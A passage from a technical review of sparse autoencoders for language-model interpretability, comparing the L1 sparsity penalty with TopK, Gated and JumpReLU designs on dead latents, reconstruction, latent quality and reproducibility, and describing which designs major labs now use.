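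This is evidence that a penalty that goes completely flat can remove something useful along with the shrinkage, although the two Gemma models tested did not have this problem. It does not show that reproducible latents are easier to interpret. It also does not contradict the low consistency that Song and colleagues measured for L1, because they compared whole dictionaries and this experiment compared the 50 most important latents. The square root and p-annealing penalties keep a small slope at every activation, whereas tanh's slope nearly disappears at large activations. No experiment has yet tested whether that difference explains why their results diverged.

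## How does the L1 design compare with its successors, and is it still used?

The best-documented large-scale use of the L1 penalty is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which applied the design to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. By July 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published an alternative without the L1 penalty.

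### Up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues followed Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty weighted by column length. They took activation vectors from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They trained three dictionaries, all with λ = 5 on rescaled inputs:

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
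|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

In all three autoencoders, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

The third dictionary had eight times as many latents as the second but only 4.3 times as many live ones. The same recipe had left under 1% of latents dead on smaller language models, but it did not do as well at this scale. Some of the "dead" latents may just fire rarely. The test sample had 10 million tokens, so a latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would probably not fire in it.

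One live latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on other bridges and monuments. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Many others each respond to one concept in several languages. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents against a written description of that latent. The model judged the strong activations highly consistent with the descriptions. The four latents were chosen because they were easy to describe, so the ratings are weak evidence about typical latents. The work showed that the L1 design can produce interpretable latents on a production model, but it did not compare L1 with any other sparsity method.

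### TopK against a tuned L1 baseline

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest latents on each input, so it needs no sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable λ.

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, compared TopK with the standard L1 design on GPT-2 small. At the same dictionary size and L0, TopK had lower squared error, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. Even when the two autoencoders had the same L0 and squared error, substituting the TopK reconstruction into the language model harmed next-token prediction less. Shrinkage explains only part of the difference, because refitting the L1 autoencoder's activations, as described earlier, did not close the gap.

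Gao and colleagues tuned the L1 baseline carefully, trying five values of λ, four learning rates and two schedules for resampling dead latents. They trained for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. The baselines had about as few dead latents as the TopK autoencoders, or fewer, so dead latents do not explain the L1 design's worse results. On models from the GPT-4 family, the group used Anthropic's newer L1 recipe for the baseline and got consistent results, though they were less confident in those runs.

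Like TopK, Gated SAEs beat the L1 design. They had already outperformed standard autoencoders in DeepMind's own tests, and they were comparable to TopK on squared error at 32,768 latents. In both designs, the L1 penalty does not apply to the final activation strengths.

OpenAI's largest TopK autoencoder had 16 million latents, of which only 7% were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. However, the language models and training procedures differed, and TopK itself explains little of the gap. Without special measures, up to 90% of latents died in OpenAI's runs too. OpenAI prevented this mainly with the tied initialisation and extra loss term described earlier.

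Even this autoencoder loses much of what the language model has learned. Substituting its reconstructions for GPT-4's activations recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against zeroing the activations, but the resulting prediction loss was similar to that expected from a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The L1 design has one practical advantage over plain TopK. Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents allowed to fire in trained autoencoders. With an L1 autoencoder, reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more latents, until all the positive ones were in use. With a TopK autoencoder, it improved until slightly past the k used in training and then became substantially worse. A user of an L1 dictionary can therefore keep the five strongest latents or all sixty without retraining. Training TopK on two values of k at once removes the problem but slightly reduces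 accuracy at the original k.

### JumpReLU and the missing baseline

JumpReLU autoencoders replace the L1 penalty with a learned threshold for each latent and a penalty on L0. Training adjusts each threshold using a gradient estimated from the encoder outputs close to it.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU autoencoders at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. At a given L0, JumpReLU reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better than Gated SAE reconstructions, and at least as well as TopK ones. All the dictionaries had about 131,000 latents and were trained on 8 billion tokens. Each JumpReLU training step also takes less compute than a Gated or TopK step, and about as much as a step for a plain ReLU autoencoder.

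The comparison did not include a standard ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. The closest design was the Gated SAE, which applies L1 to its gate. Gated SAEs had earlier outperformed standard ones on Gemma-7B, even when the standard ones had 50% more latents, so JumpReLU very probably outperforms the standard design too. But this inference combines two studies on different language models, and it doesn't show how large the gap is.

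JumpReLU latents were about as easy to interpret as those of the other two designs. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 autoencoders, and the three designs received similar ratings. JumpReLU's automated interpretability scores were slightly higher than Gated's on average, but scores varied much more within each design than between designs.

The Gated SAEs did better in one respect, with fewer latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary, or fewer than 80 in 131,000. With a cutoff of 1% of tokens, the advantage disappeared, and at higher L0 the Gated SAEs had considerably more latents above the cutoff than JumpReLU. An L1 penalty on the gate therefore seems to limit only the most frequent latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs may already be close to the best frontier possible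 without very frequent latents. If they are right, part of JumpReLU's lead comes from a few dozen latents that are hard to interpret.

### Did better reconstruction bring better latents?

A better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not always make an autoencoder more useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder, with a column for every possible direction, could reconstruct every input perfectly with a single active latent, but its code would contain no information about the structure of the data. They therefore ran two tests of the latents themselves on GPT-2 small.

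The first test used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, the group looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. TopK generally scored better than L1. The difference must come from the encoder rows rather than shrinkage, because the test used each encoder output before the activation function and fitted a new scale and offset to it. This fits the earlier evidence that L1 training does lasting damage beyond the activation strengths. The group described the measure as quite noisy, and the measure also assumes that people can guess which features a good dictionary should contain.

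The other test searched for simple text patterns that predict when a latent fires. An automatic procedure took up to 16 passages on which the latent was active, cut each one to the shortest ending that still activated it, and replaced unimportant tokens with wildcards. At a similar L0, the share of a latent's activations that the patterns matched was over 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for L1 latents. The share of pattern matches on which the latent fired was slightly higher for L1 latents, with TopK latents scoring a little over 0.9 times as high. One would expect both results if L1 latents respond reliably to their main pattern but also fire, often weakly, on many unrelated tokens. The method can only express very simple patterns, so it provides little evidence about abstract latents.

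Using SAEBench, a broader set of tests, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy did not reliably improve concept detection, the separation of related features, or automated interpretability scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, cites an experiment by Saraswatula and Klindt in which rescaling the inputs to have equal variance in every direction made reconstructions worse but improved classification from a few latents, for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders.

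Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize squared error and L0 in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. Neither measure reflects whether a dictionary has separate latents for a word's different meanings, which the paper tests directly. For example, an autoencoder could reconstruct the vector for "bank" almost perfectly using a latent that fires equally for the river and money senses.

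*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), by David Chanin, finds noise in several of the metrics used in these newer tests, and cases where a metric fails to track how well an autoencoder recovers known features. Small differences between designs on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that either design is better. TopK and Gated SAEs have a well-established advantage over L1 in reconstruction, but their advantage in latent quality is smaller and depends on the test.

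### Latents that reappear in a second run

L1 most clearly beats its successors on reproducibility. Delisle and Tan's main result, described in the previous section, is that the 50 most important latents of an L1 autoencoder almost always reappear after retraining from a different random start. They call a latent important if setting it to zero makes the language model's predictions much worse. A latent reappears if some column in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own column.

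Language models produce extremely large values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates, mostly at a few token positions. Because of them, a single direction can account for nearly all the variance in a layer. The table compares TopK and L1 dictionaries with four latents per dimension and an average L0 between 58 and 64. The percentages are averages over every pair among five training runs.

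| Model | Variance in the main direction | TopK, top 50 | TopK, all live latents | L1, top 50 | L1, all live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.4% | 49.9% | 96.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.8% | 46.5% | 99.1% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 60.4% | 66.8% | 98.9% | 80.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 9.2% | 62.8% | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 82.4% | 58.3% | 98.1% | 73.8% |
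| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 83.7% | 58.1% | 94.6% | 74.3% |

In the first four models, the most important TopK latents were less likely to reappear than an average latent. BatchTopK and JumpReLU showed the same pattern, but the JumpReLU version tested here reset its thresholds on a schedule instead of learning them, so the result may not apply to the original JumpReLU design. Gated SAEs varied widely, from 11% on GPT-2 to 99% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Pythia-6.9B, increasing the coefficient on the gate from 7 to 8 raised the figure from 15% to 77%.

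A small example shows why TopK leaves the choice of latents open. Suppose an input has strength 10 along the main direction v and nothing else. One latent with column v can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. So can two latents whose columns lie 60 degrees to either side of v, each with an activation of 10, because their sideways parts cancel:

```
10 × (0.5, 0.87) + 10 × (0.5, −0.87) = (10, 0)
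```

Both solutions have zero error, and TopK gives them the same loss if k is at least 2. The two columns can also tilt away from v in any perpendicular direction, so each training run may produce a different pair. The L1 norm differs between the solutions, at 10 for the single latent and 20 for the pair.

The example also explains why such latents look important. Zeroing one of the pair leaves an error of (5, 8.7), and three-quarters of the squared error lies in the sideways direction, where the input had no component. In trained autoencoders, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent.

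To test the explanation, they added an L1 term to the loss of TopK autoencoders for GPT-2. As its coefficient rose from 0 to 0.3, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the main direction changed by less than 1%. In the previous section's Gated SAE experiment, a penalty on the activation strengths also made the important latents reproducible.

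With the penalty, the number of partly aligned latents grew from about 65 to about 1,300 per dictionary, although the example suggests that one or two latents pointing along v should have replaced them. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now reappeared in other runs, up from 3%. So the L1 term made the choice among overlapping solutions more consistent without reducing them to the simplest one.

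Delisle and Tan also fixed the problem without L1, by removing the main direction from the inputs before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 TopK latents then reappeared. L1 was still more reproducible across the whole dictionary. On GPT-2 with the main direction removed, 82% of all live L1 latents reappeared, compared with 44% for TopK. Massive activations therefore cannot be the only reason L1 training is more reproducible.

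In Delisle and Tan's whole-dictionary figures, L1 autoencoders were more consistent across runs than Gated SAEs in all eight models tested, by 78% to 41% on GPT-2. Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Delisle and Tan count matches above a fixed cosine and leave out dead latents, and the ranking may depend on choices like these. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that L1 autoencoders share more latents across runs than TopK ones at similar sparsity.

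Reproducibility is useful to anyone who wants to publish a finding about a particular latent, but a reproducible latent can still be wrong. L1 training has systematic biases, such as merging features that often occur together, so two runs on the same data could learn the same merged direction. The comparison also matched the designs on sparsity, and at equal sparsity L1 autoencoders usually reconstruct less accurately.

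Massive activations complicate comparisons of reconstruction as well. If the main direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

```
unexplained share outside the main direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)
```

TopK autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. This makes a variance-explained figure such as the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet hard to compare with figures from other models. The OpenAI comparison on GPT-2 largely avoids this problem because OpenAI rescaled every activation vector to the same length. After rescaling, OpenAI's published GPT-2 dictionaries leave a share of the variance outside the main direction unexplained that is only about 1.03 times the unexplained share of the total variance.

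### What researchers train now

Anthropic, which had used the L1 penalty at the largest documented scale, replaced it in January 2025 with the recipe described earlier, which combines JumpReLU and a tanh penalty. The recipe also includes a small penalty on latents that do not fire, which Anthropic found extremely helpful against dead latents, and sets the initial encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input. The team offered the recipe as a starting point for other groups and had not tested all its parts separately. It published no comparison with the L1 version, so the switch shows which method the team preferred but not how much it improved results.

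Anthropic kept much of the L1 recipe after the change. It still scales the inputs to an average length of √n and weights the penalty by column length. It also still raises the coefficient from zero, but now over all of training instead of the first 5%. The encoder still starts as the transpose of the decoder, but is now multiplied by n/m. This keeps the initial reconstruction from growing with the number of latents, as it did in the 2024 version.

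Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection uses JumpReLU, and OpenAI built its published method around TopK. So by early 2025, the three companies that did the most to scale up sparse autoencoders in 2024 had all settled on alternatives to ReLU with L1.

Researchers still train L1 autoencoders in 2026, mostly in small experiments and as baselines. Brzozowski and Chung did so, as did Jedryszek and Crook, and *SynthSAEBench* includes the design. Delisle and Tan used TopK for their main experiments and trained ReLU autoencoders with L1 to test whether the sparsity objective mattered.

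One reason for the design's decline is that its sparsity is hard to control, as their settings illustrate. For TopK, they set k to 64 in every model. To bring the L1 autoencoders near the same sparsity, they had to tune λ separately for each model, with values from 0.73 on Llama-3.1-8B to 11.9 on Gemma-2-9B. Even then, the average L0 in the first round ranged from 49 to 74, and they ran a second round with closer matching.
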